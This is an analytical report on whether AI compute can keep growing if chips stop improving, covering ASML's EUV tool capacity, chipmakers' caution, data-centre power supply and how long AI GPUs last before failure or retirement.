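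Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to deliver 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to about 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, chipmakers could then make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. This is an upper limit because it leaves no EUV tools to make chips for phones, PCs or ordinary servers. The calculation excludes China's chipmakers because ASML doesn't sell them EUV tools.

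An increase from 300 tools in 2026 to 700 in 2030 is growth of about 24% a year. Factories keep their old tools when they buy new ones, so the total rises steadily, but even large increases in ASML's output take a long time to change the total much.

ASML's plans are now somewhat more ambitious than Patel's forecast. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA tools, the standard kind of EUV machine. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The two increases would bring capacity to about 110 tools in 2028, more than Patel had expected for 2030. The table compares Patel's forecast with two extensions of ASML's plan, assuming that chipmakers start 2026 with 275 tools, the middle of Patel's range, and retire none.

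| EUV tools delivered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total at end of 2030 | Growth of total per year | Ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast, with 2028 and 2029 filled in | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 705 | 21% | 201 GW |
| ASML's plan, then level | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 755 | 22% | 216 GW |
| ASML's plan, then 30% more each year | 65 | 85 | 110 | 143 | 186 | 864 | 26% | 247 GW |

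The growth rate in the top row is lower than 24% because the table spreads the increase over five full years of deliveries. Even in the bottom row, where ASML almost triples its output in four years, the number of tools grows by only 26% a year.

ASML may do better than this. In October it said that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the company is examining how to expand by more than 30% in 2028. Some customers have shown interest in tools for 2029 and 2030. According to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the expansion announced in July needs no new cleanrooms at ASML, so the company has not yet used its slowest and most expensive option, which is to build them. But even if ASML doubled its deliveries in 2028 instead of raising them by 30%, the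 total at the end of that year would be only about 11% higher.

Suppliers make it hard to build the tools much faster. The light source, which fires lasers at droplets of molten tin to produce ultraviolet light, comes from San Diego. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each tool, and a tiny flaw in coating or curvature makes a mirror useless. Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and it takes years to train more.

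Faster tools are a more promising way to raise the ceiling. Patel leaves them out of the calculation for simplicity, but the throughput of EUV tools has more than doubled since the early models. ASML is working on brighter light sources that would expose wafers more quickly, and it also sells upgrades for machines that customers already have. Nordqvist reports that servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's total sales. If upgrades and newer models made the average tool 50% faster, 700 tools could support 300 gigawatts a year instead of 200. Tools could keep getting faster even if chip technology stalled, because a faster EUV tool makes more chips without having to make them any better.

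The number of passes per gigawatt can also change. It is rising in memory because newer generations of DRAM use more EUV layers, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But engineers can reduce it. TSMC's first version of N3 was expensive and had poor yields, and most customers adopted a later version that uses far fewer EUV layers. DRAM makers hope to stack memory cells vertically around 2030, which would produce many more bits per pass.

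How soon AI reaches the ceiling depends on the share of EUV tools it already uses. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, the chips for it would occupy about 70 tools, roughly a quarter of those in use. This share is lower than AI's 60% of N3 because many EUV tools make N2 and 5-nanometre wafers or memory, or belong to Samsung and Intel. AI could expand into that capacity, although much of the expansion would require new designs or converted factories.

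If chips stopped improving, computing power would grow in proportion to gigawatts. Suppose output started at 20 gigawatts in 2026 and grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of computing power sold. It would reach 125 gigawatts in 2028 and more than 300 in 2029, well above the ceiling for that year even on ASML's faster path. If it grew 1.6-fold a year, like the number of chips in leading clusters, it would reach about 130 gigawatts in 2030 and use around two thirds of all EUV capacity. If it started at 30 gigawatts, to include data centres outside the United States, the same growth would bring it closer to the limit, at almost 200 gigawatts by 2030.

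These dates are rough, because 20 gigawatts is a forecast and most of the chips installed in 2026 are Blackwells, which need less EUV capacity than Rubins. The comparison of growth rates is more reliable. AI chip output can grow quickly while AI is taking a larger share of EUV capacity, but once AI uses most of that capacity, output can grow only as fast as the capacity itself. With 24% more tools a year and, say, 10% higher throughput per tool, output would grow about 36% a year.

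### What a stall would free for volume

Chipmakers now put much of their money and many of their best engineers into the next node. If there were no next node, they could use that money and those engineers to make more chips on the current one.

TSMC is already doing a little of this. Wei said in April that the company had not in the past added capacity to a node once the node reached its target, but was now building new fabs for N3 because of AI. TSMC normally reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node, because production engineers there need to work closely with the research teams. Without a new node, it could use that land for N3 too. ASML is making a similar change on a smaller scale by converting cleanroom space from research to production.

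A new node also adds fairly little compared with what more wafers could provide. TSMC says its A14 node will fit close to 20% more transistors than N2 into the same area. A chipmaker could get the same increase by processing about 20% more wafers on N2. This would take more electricity, because A14 also uses 25–30% less power at the same speed.

The largest benefit would come from fabs that stay current. If a chipmaker adds the same amount of leading-edge capacity every year and each fab is out of date for AI after five years, the chipmaker will never have more than five years' worth of useful capacity. If the technology stands still, it will have ten years' worth after ten years, without increasing its construction budget. The machines last long enough for this, and Patel expects EUV tools from around 2020 to still be working in 2030.

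Production also gets easier with time. TSMC expects the start of N2 production to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, but its margins on old nodes are generally very high once it has written off the machines. Memory makers would also save money by staying on one DRAM generation, since even a small step to the next requires them to refit much of the factory.

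All of this holds only if chip process nodes stop improving. If nodes kept improving while the price per FLOP stayed flat, TSMC would still have to build for each new node to keep its phone customers, and the stall in price per FLOP would free very little capacity.

### Why chipmakers hold back

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, according to Patel, and depends on 3.5 EUV tools that cost about $1.2 billion. Chipmakers and their suppliers have still been cautious, expanding more slowly than they physically could, mainly because they remember earlier booms.

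A fab takes many years to pay for itself, and a boom can end before then. Memory makers ordered their last round of fabs before the losses of 2023. If demand for AI fell, cloud companies could cancel future purchases, but TSMC would be left with the factories. TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT was released.

Patel describes how this caution adds up along the supply chain. AI developers know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and its suppliers plan for fewer still. When TSMC has to choose between customers, it often favours ordinary processors over AI chips because it considers the processor business more stable. Nvidia got around this by placing early orders that it could not cancel, which moved some of the risk from TSMC to Nvidia.

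TSMC also tries to check for itself whether the demand is real. In October, Wei said that the company had sent staff to inspect the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, and that they were satisfied with what they saw.

ASML has had the opposite experience. At the peak of the pandemic boom, van Gerven reports, it could meet only about half the demand for its machines. So it prepared an expansion that it could start when needed, and that expansion is now under way. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet has told investors that ASML will do everything it can to avoid becoming the bottleneck. But ASML has to hire people and order parts before its customers commit, and those customers can still change their plans.

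A stall in chip technology could make chipmakers either more or less willing to build fabs. New fabs would be safer investments, because better technology would not make them obsolete. But customers would have one less reason to replace their chips. Once data centres were full, chipmakers could sell chips only for expansion or to replace broken ones. A fab built for rapid growth might then be largely idle, even though its technology was still current.

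Buyers could persuade suppliers to take the risk by paying for capacity in advance. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools two years later, but doubts that ASML would agree. A large buyer could also build its own fab, as Elon Musk wants to do.

### Terafab

Terafab is a chip factory that Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. When Musk announced it, he complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron would not expand nearly as fast as he needed. Intel had joined the project by April 2026.

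In October, TSMC said it was talking to Terafab as well. According to 张, Wei said they were discussing whether TSMC could use the new factory's capacity. They had not reached an agreement, and several kinds of partnership were still possible, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. TSMC was also studying Texas as a location for fabs of its own.

That condition concerns the hardest part of the project, developing a leading process. Patel thinks Musk could build a cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts that a newcomer could develop such a process quickly. Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung have experience doing this, and Patel thinks even Intel and Samsung are not very good at it. If TSMC or Intel ran the factory, Musk would not need to develop a process from scratch.

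The planned size is a bigger obstacle. Musk has talked about a million wafers a month, which would be several times TSMC's N3 output in 2026. If these were all N3-class wafers with 20 EUV layers, they would need 240 million EUV passes a year, or about 400 tools. That is more than all the EUV tools in the world in early 2026, and would take ASML almost four years to make at the rate it plans for 2028.

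Terafab would also be unlikely to make ASML expand much beyond its current plans. Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says* reports that the increases ASML announced in July for 2027 and 2028 already account for the project's demand. Unless ASML makes even more tools, those that go to Terafab will be unavailable to TSMC, Samsung and memory makers.

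## Can data centres and electricity supply keep pace if chips stop becoming more efficient?

Newer chips do more operations per unit of energy, so AI's electricity use has grown more slowly than its compute. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, the two would grow at the same rate. Electricity supply could probably support compute growing 1.6-fold a year until about 2030, but only with a lot of on-site generation and data centres that switch off at peak times. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, demand would exceed supply within about three years.

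### How much demand efficiency has absorbed

The power that a set of chips needs depends on its speed and its efficiency:

*power in watts = FLOP/s ÷ FLOP per joule*

Epoch AI estimates that leading AI GPUs have become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and a broader set of GPUs 26%. If compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows about 1.8-fold. On the logarithmic measure we used for chips and dollars, efficiency has therefore offset a little over a third of the growth in power that the added compute would otherwise have required.

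The result is almost the same for the largest sites. Their record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that their record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Capacity per watt has therefore improved about 1.4-fold a year.

The next generation of sites relies on chips continuing to become more efficient. xAI's Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power (the power for its computing hardware) at 946 megawatts. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in 2028 on only 1,632 megawatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, it would need about 3,200 megawatts.

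Data-centre owners could still save some power if chips stopped becoming more efficient. GPUs use only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and conversion losses. But a whole facility draws just 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, so eliminating all the energy used for cooling and lost in conversion would be a one-time saving of only 17–29%.

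If the price per FLOP stopped falling but chips kept getting more efficient, power use would still grow more slowly than compute, as it does now. The calculations below assume that efficiency stops improving too.

### From 20 gigawatts to 300

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), including cooling. This is roughly the peak demand of New York State. About a fifth of those chips were probably still waiting to be installed. Not counting cooling, the hardware in operation at the start of 2026 therefore needed somewhat under 20 GW, which we round up to 20.

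| IT power at the start of each year, in GW | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency frozen | 20 | 50 | 125 | 313 | 781 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold | 20 | 36 | 64 | 114 | 203 |
| Compute grows 1.6-fold a year, efficiency frozen | 20 | 32 | 51 | 82 | 131 |

The two frozen rows are slightly too high, because the newest chips are already more efficient than the average chip in use. If all new chips matched those in Colossus 2, the later figures would be roughly a fifth lower.

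If chips stop becoming more efficient and compute grows 1.6-fold a year (bottom row), AI would need less electricity in 2030 than if chips keep improving and compute grows at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year (middle row). If power companies are preparing for the recent trend to continue, they are already preparing to supply more electricity than the slower path would require.

Including cooling and losses, the fast path reaches about 375–440 GW at the start of 2029, and the slow path reaches 160–180 GW a year later. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that all data centres, including those that don't run AI, will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. That implies average world generation of around 3,600 GW. If the data centres ran at full load, the fast path would use 10–12% of this and the slow path 4–5%.

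Annual growth would be harder to meet. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that world electricity demand rose 3% that year, so power plants delivered about 100 GW more on average than the year before. The fast path would add about 225–260 GW of data centres during 2028, more than twice as much. The slow path would add 60–70 GW in 2029. The three makers of the largest gas turbines can together produce about 60 GW of them a year, so even the slow path would need almost their entire output or other kinds of generation.

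The IEA expects much slower growth than either path. In its central projection, AI-focused data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, an increase of about 25% a year, although their consumption grew 50% in 2025. If the power supply followed that projection, compute would triple over the five years if chips became no more efficient, and grow about 16-fold if their efficiency improved by 40% a year.

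### What has to be built, and how long it takes

Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, says data centres typically take 12–18 months to build. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The equipment that supplies their power often takes longer.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's findings, and *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, both list waiting times for this equipment. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) gives figures for connecting new power plants to the American grid.

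| Part | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre building | 12–18 months |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years (IEA) or 1–3 years (Foley & Lardner) |
| Large gas turbine | 5 years (IEA) or 2–4 years (Foley & Lardner) |
| Reciprocating engine (a large piston engine) | 1–3 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant, United States | 55 months (median in 2023) |

Grid connections are slow because the operator first has to simulate how each new plant or large customer would affect power flows at peak demand. It then estimates the cost of any upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. If a developer withdraws, the operator may have to repeat its studies for projects further back in the queue. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests that American grids have received since 2000, partly because many had applied for several locations at once.

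Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue for grid connections. In October 2025, projects totalling 143.5 GW were seeking to connect to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Many will never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them.

Cooling is less of an obstacle, though it is getting more complicated. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to water, which releases it outdoors. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, so designers have to keep changing the cooling and wiring. If chip designs stopped changing, they could build the same system repeatedly.

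That would also help with labour, which Patel considers a very large constraint. The 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 construction workers at its peak. If every gigawatt needed as many workers for a year, the slow path would require about 250,000 to 290,000 in 2029, and the fast path around a million in 2028. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and companies to ship large sections from factories in Asia with servers, cooling and power equipment already connected, so that sites need fewer electricians and plumbers.

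Companies can order most of these parts in parallel and in advance. Patel says much of Google's capital spending in 2026 is for data centres that will open in 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Long waits therefore do less harm when buyers can predict what they will need. If efficiency suddenly stalled, the power they had ordered would run much less compute than they expected, and getting more could take two to five years.

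### What developers finished and what they delayed

Developers have finished several very large projects. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power and that Abilene had 824. That April, Abilene had about 300 megawatts in operation. Colossus 2 had no working chips in early September 2025, the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by mid-October, and twice as many by April 2026.

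Many other projects are late. Sightline Climate found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. In early 2026, it found that about 140 projects, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Since building usually takes at least a year, it predicted that much of the rest would be late. Latitude Media reports that Sightline expected delays at 30–50% of large data centres, and that a quarter of the projects had not said how they would get power.

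SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, rejects these figures. It checked them against its own model, trained on satellite images, and found more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. The IEA's data are some evidence that Sightline undercounts. According to Latitude Media, the 16 GW planned for 2026 was nearly triple what developers built in 2025, which implies that they built 5 or 6 GW. Yet data centres' electricity use rose by about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, equivalent to 8 GW of continuous demand. Some of the increase may have come from filling older buildings, and Sightline counts only large projects, so the comparison is not conclusive.

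Announcements are an even poorer guide to how much capacity will open. Developers may build only about a third of the data-centre capacity they have announced in the United States, according to an estimate reported in EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026). Politics could reduce that further. The analytics firm Orennia says the November midterm elections created new risks for 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

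Even widespread delays would slow growth only modestly, as long as they didn't keep getting worse. In 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction worldwide by 2030. With compute growing 1.6-fold a year, having a fifth less compute than planned would put the industry about six months behind.

### A physical limit or an extra cost?

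Patel thinks companies can solve the power problem by paying for less efficient equipment. Only three firms make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, but Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generators. Data centres can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, piston engines, fuel cells, or solar or wind power with batteries. Patel expects several of these options to supply tens of gigawatts each, and about half of new data-centre capacity to have its own generation by the end of the decade.

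Data centres could plausibly pay for more expensive power, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel says alternatives at $3,500 would still be worthwhile. At that price, a gigawatt of generation costs $3.5 billion, compared with about $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI capacity. Running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour, including the purchase of the chip, and doubling the price of electricity would raise this to only about $1.50. Electricity would remain a small part of the cost if chips stopped becoming more efficient, unless competition made them much cheaper.

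xAI has shown that on-site power can be quick. Its first Memphis data centre reportedly had only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The turbines also caused harm. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

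Contrary to Patel, the think tank CSIS argues in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* that power supply, rather than silicon, now limits how quickly companies can deploy new compute. Microsoft, for example, could not fill $80 billion of cloud orders because it lacked power, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid, also failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand.

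But chipmakers cannot make enough chips to meet demand in 2026, and they would have trouble selling them if power were the main limit everywhere. This suggests that chips are at least as scarce as power for now, though some companies and regions are clearly short of electricity.

Works in Progress agrees with Patel that the United States has enough electricity, but considers the grid connection the bottleneck. It treats on-site generation as a temporary solution because grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper. The IEA has similar doubts about on-site generation, because an AI data centre's power use can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which is difficult for a gas plant to follow. To supply such a site reliably, an owner has to build 30–70% more generating capacity than the site needs. Even 70% more would raise the cost in Patel's example to only about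 $6 billion per gigawatt, so getting the additional generators is the larger problem.

The two sides differ most on how much on-site power data centres will have by 2030. Patel says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts of gas-powered generation, but the IEA expects only about 15–27 GW of on-site gas power to be running by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers have proposed 70 GW at data centres and that only 5.6 GW is under construction. The orders show that buyers are willing to pay, but the IEA's figures are better evidence of how much will be running by 2030.

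On the slow path, data centres would need about 130–155 GW more power at the start of 2030 than in 2026. If on-site generation supplied half of that, as Patel expects, it would be at least twice the IEA's upper estimate. The grid would have to supply the rest.

Electricity supply may be able to keep pace, because grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest and leave much of their equipment idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free 76 GW for data centres if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% at times of peak demand, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Patel thinks batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free about 200 GW. But Patel says the regulatory mechanism would not be easy, and Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be cutting their peak demand if it were simple.

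Data centres use only 3–4% of American grid power, so comparing their growth rate with the grid's can overstate the strain they cause. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centres' power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%, but that 19% adds less than 1% a year to total demand. Growth would be a real problem at the rate Patel expects, with data centres' share reaching 10% by 2028. That is an increase of about 3 percentage points a year, which is more than the whole grid's growth.

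If data centres obtained the 76 GW and the upper end of the IEA's on-site estimate, they would have about 100 GW of the 130–155 GW they need. New grid supply and data centres outside the United States could plausibly provide the rest over four years. The fast path would need about 350–410 GW more within three years. Buyers could afford expensive electricity, but they could not get that much equipment, or enough workers to install it, in time.

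### Using the same site again

A data centre's building, transformers and grid connection can serve more than one generation of chips, so owners can currently add compute without more power by replacing old chips. If efficiency improves 40% a year, replacing five-year-old chips provides more than five times as much compute from the same electricity. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, replacing them would no longer provide this gain, and every increase in compute would need more power.

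Replacing the hardware would at least be easier if the design stayed the same, because the owner could put a new chip where the old one had been. When designs change, a building for older racks may need new cooling and wiring before it can hold the newer ones. A current rack of AI servers uses about 120 to 140 kilowatts, and Patel expects racks in a coming Nvidia generation to use almost a megawatt.

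The largest AI sites are too new to show how well this works. Anthropic now uses the original Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 4, so a site can at least stay in use after its first purpose ends. On-site generators can also be reused. xAI planned to keep its Memphis turbines for emergencies once it had a full grid connection.

Reusing the space and power freed by retired chips would help little while installations were growing fast. If chips lasted five years and annual installations grew 60% a year, retiring chips would free enough space and power for only about a tenth of the new ones, because the industry was installing far fewer five years earlier. At 25% growth, they would free enough for about a third. If installations stopped growing, every new chip could eventually go into an existing site.

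## How long do AI chips last, and what ends their service?

Owners usually retire AI chips that still work, because newer ones would earn more in the same space. If new chips stopped being better, owners would keep the old ones until they broke or cost too much to repair. The failure records suggest that most chips could run for more than six years, and keeping them that long would make computing capacity much cheaper to own.

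People who argue about how long a chip lasts often mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when the owner would make more money by switching it off or replacing it. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price as an expense. The owner estimates this number in advance, and it doesn't affect whether the chip still works.

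### How chips wear out

Processors have no moving parts, but heat, voltage and current slowly change their materials. In the tiny wires of a logic chip, the current pushes metal atoms along and leaves gaps, which can eventually break the connection. This is called electromigration, and engineers estimate how long a wire will survive it with Black's equation:

*median lifetime = A × J^(−n) × e^(E ÷ kT)*

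J is the current density, T the absolute temperature, k Boltzmann's constant and E the energy an atom needs to move. Engineers measure A, n and E for each material. E is typically 0.7 to 0.9 electronvolts, so a wire lasts about twice as long at 75°C as at 85°C.

Transistors also age. Their insulating layers trap electric charge, which makes the transistors switch more slowly, and defects can build up in these layers until current leaks through. Chipmakers allow for the slowing by running new chips somewhat below their maximum speed, so that older chips still finish each step on time.

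Memory cells hold each bit as a small charge that constantly leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Heat makes the charge leak faster, and a cell that leaks too fast produces errors. HBM has another weakness in the solder balls that join its stacked chips. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an anonymous primer, puts the distance between them at 10 to 30 micrometres.

Temperature changes are the main cause of damage to solder joints. The chip, its package and the circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm up, which strains the joints between them and can make cracks grow. Frequent switching between idle and full load therefore does more damage than steady work. This switching happens in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 models, reports that tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or restarted together,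 changing the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts.

### Seven years of Titan

The most detailed long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. According to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*, Titan failed an early 14-day stress test, completing 92–93% of its work when it needed 95% to pass. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the GPUs went through three rounds of repairs, two to their mechanical assembly and one to their circuit boards.

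*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed in its supercomputer before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a memory error that the hardware could not correct and 1,127 lost their connection to the server's main processor, a combined 22%. Both events were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board, so many of these GPUs probably had a faulty part rather than a worn-out processor. The other 15,099 had not failed by the time they were removed or the supercomputer was shut down.

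The GPUs ran for different lengths of time, so the 22% is not a failure rate for any fixed number of years. Survival analysis corrects for this by counting each GPU only while it was in use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads the survival curves for the bottom cage of each cabinet, where cold air came in, as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs there lasted three years. After six years, more than 90% of those in the coolest positions and more than 60% of those in the warmest were still working.

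Goedecke looked only at the bottom cage, to leave out badly cooled GPUs, and Titan as a whole did worse. A later analysis of the same data, *SSH-Net* (2026), finds that GPUs in the top cage were more likely to suffer both kinds of failure. Ostrouchov and colleagues conclude that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. Across more than 100,000 GPU-years, Titan had about 4 failures per 100 GPUs a year. Today's AI chips draw much more power than Titan's did, but many also have liquid cooling, so their failure rate could be higher or lower.

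### Why 9% of H100s do not die every year

A much higher rate for the H100, 9% a year, comes from the Llama 3 training run. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their HBM, or 220 in total. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, scaled this up to a full year:

*220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%*

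Shilov then tripled the figure to get 27% over three years. The Llama 3 paper gives inconsistent figures for faulty GPUs. It lists 148 and says they caused 30.1% of the interruptions, but 30.1% would be only 126, which would lower the yearly rate to about 8%.

The bigger problem is that a GPU can interrupt such a run without failing permanently. The GPUs work in step, so one that stops, even briefly, can force the whole job to restart, and that GPU is often usable again soon afterwards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPUs recover on Delta, a cluster of 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois. When a row of memory fails, the GPU replaces it with a spare row. A reset or reboot clears many other errors, although one such recovery took 23 hours. GPU servers on Delta were available 99.5% of the time.

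The same faulty machine can also interrupt a run repeatedly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, in which 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations came from just seven servers. If each server had eight GPUs, Shilov's method would give a yearly failure rate of about 3% for this run, or 5% if it included every fault in the connections between GPUs, storage and processors. The 3% rate is about a third of the earlier run's because Meta had fixed some specific faults and was removing malfunctioning GPUs from the run more aggressively, not because GPUs had become more durable. Removing them prevents interruptions but may increase replacements.

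Counting interruptions can be misleading, as data from Meta's research clusters show. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of data from two clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. They found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in the larger cluster and 2.3 in the smaller. With eight GPUs per server, that is equivalent to 30 and 11 failures per 100 GPUs a year. But the failures included broken network links and file systems, and for a while in late 2023 a driver bug was the main cause. The measured rate also tended to rise whenever Meta added a new health check, because the check detected faults that had probably existed already.

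Kokolis and colleagues also found 40 servers that failed repeatedly, 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller. The GPU was the cause in only 28% of cases. Heavy use still seems to affect how often GPUs need replacing. Meta replaced them about three times as often in the larger cluster, and the researchers suggest that its jobs may have put more strain on them.

Counts of replaced cards are the most direct evidence. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that Delta's operators replaced six cards among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. That is 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates are uncertain because there were so few replacements, and the 95% interval for the H100 runs from 0.1% to 3%. Delta's GPUs were also fairly lightly used. In Cui and colleagues' data, the A100s were busy about half the time and the H100s about a fifth. But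 Zeoli also cites Oak Ridge, where almost 28,000 V100s ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years and only 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error.

| Record | Event counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | Uncorrectable memory error or lost connection | About 4 |
| Llama 3 run, H100s | Interruption due to a GPU or its memory | 9 |
| Later Meta run, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption due to a GPU or its memory | About 3 |
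| Meta's research clusters, A100s | Infrastructure failure of any kind | 30 and 11 |
| Delta, A100s | Card replaced | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100s | Card replaced | 0.82 |

We assume below that 5% of chips wear out each year. This is a cautious estimate, well above the replacement rates on Delta and slightly above the failure rate on Titan. None of these records covers H100s or Blackwells in their seventh or eighth year, when wear could make failures more common.

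### Where "one to three years" came from

Many articles give a much shorter physical life of one to three years. The figure comes from a 2024 Twitter post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect thought a GPU in constant heavy use would last "three years at most". Shilov reported this but said he could not verify the architect's identity.

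As the claim spread, writers stopped including the warning. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the claim with a caveat. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025) said that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years, but its only source on physical failure was the same architect. Sayers's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (August 2026) still presented the figure as fact.

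Goedecke thinks the quotation probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. He doesn't doubt that the architect was real, but points out that people in these interviews have a reason to sound certain. The architect also gave only an impression, with no failure data to support it.

Many older AI chips are still in use. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which says that Google runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making A100s in 2020, so the oldest were then nearly six years old.

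Cloud companies have also announced when they would retire particular chips. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's Azure retired its K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in 2023, seven to nine years after their launch, and planned to retire the V100 in 2025, after about seven and a half years. (Ornn has a commercial interest in this debate.) Google Cloud switched off its last P100s in September 2026, according to Zeoli, who says that chip failure was not the reason for any of these retirements.

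These ages overstate how long a typical chip served because they are counted from the product's launch, and cloud providers bought many of the chips later. We also can't tell from a few surviving TPUs how many others failed. But if heavy use wore out GPUs within three years, cloud providers would have had to buy large numbers of replacements for outdated chips to keep these services running.

### When it pays to retire a working chip

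An owner should keep a chip while it earns more than it costs to run, unless a new chip in the same place would earn more:

*keep the chip while its revenue − its running costs > what a new chip in its place would net, or zero if there is room for both*

A new chip's net earnings are its revenue minus its running costs (power, space and upkeep) and the yearly cost of buying and owning it.

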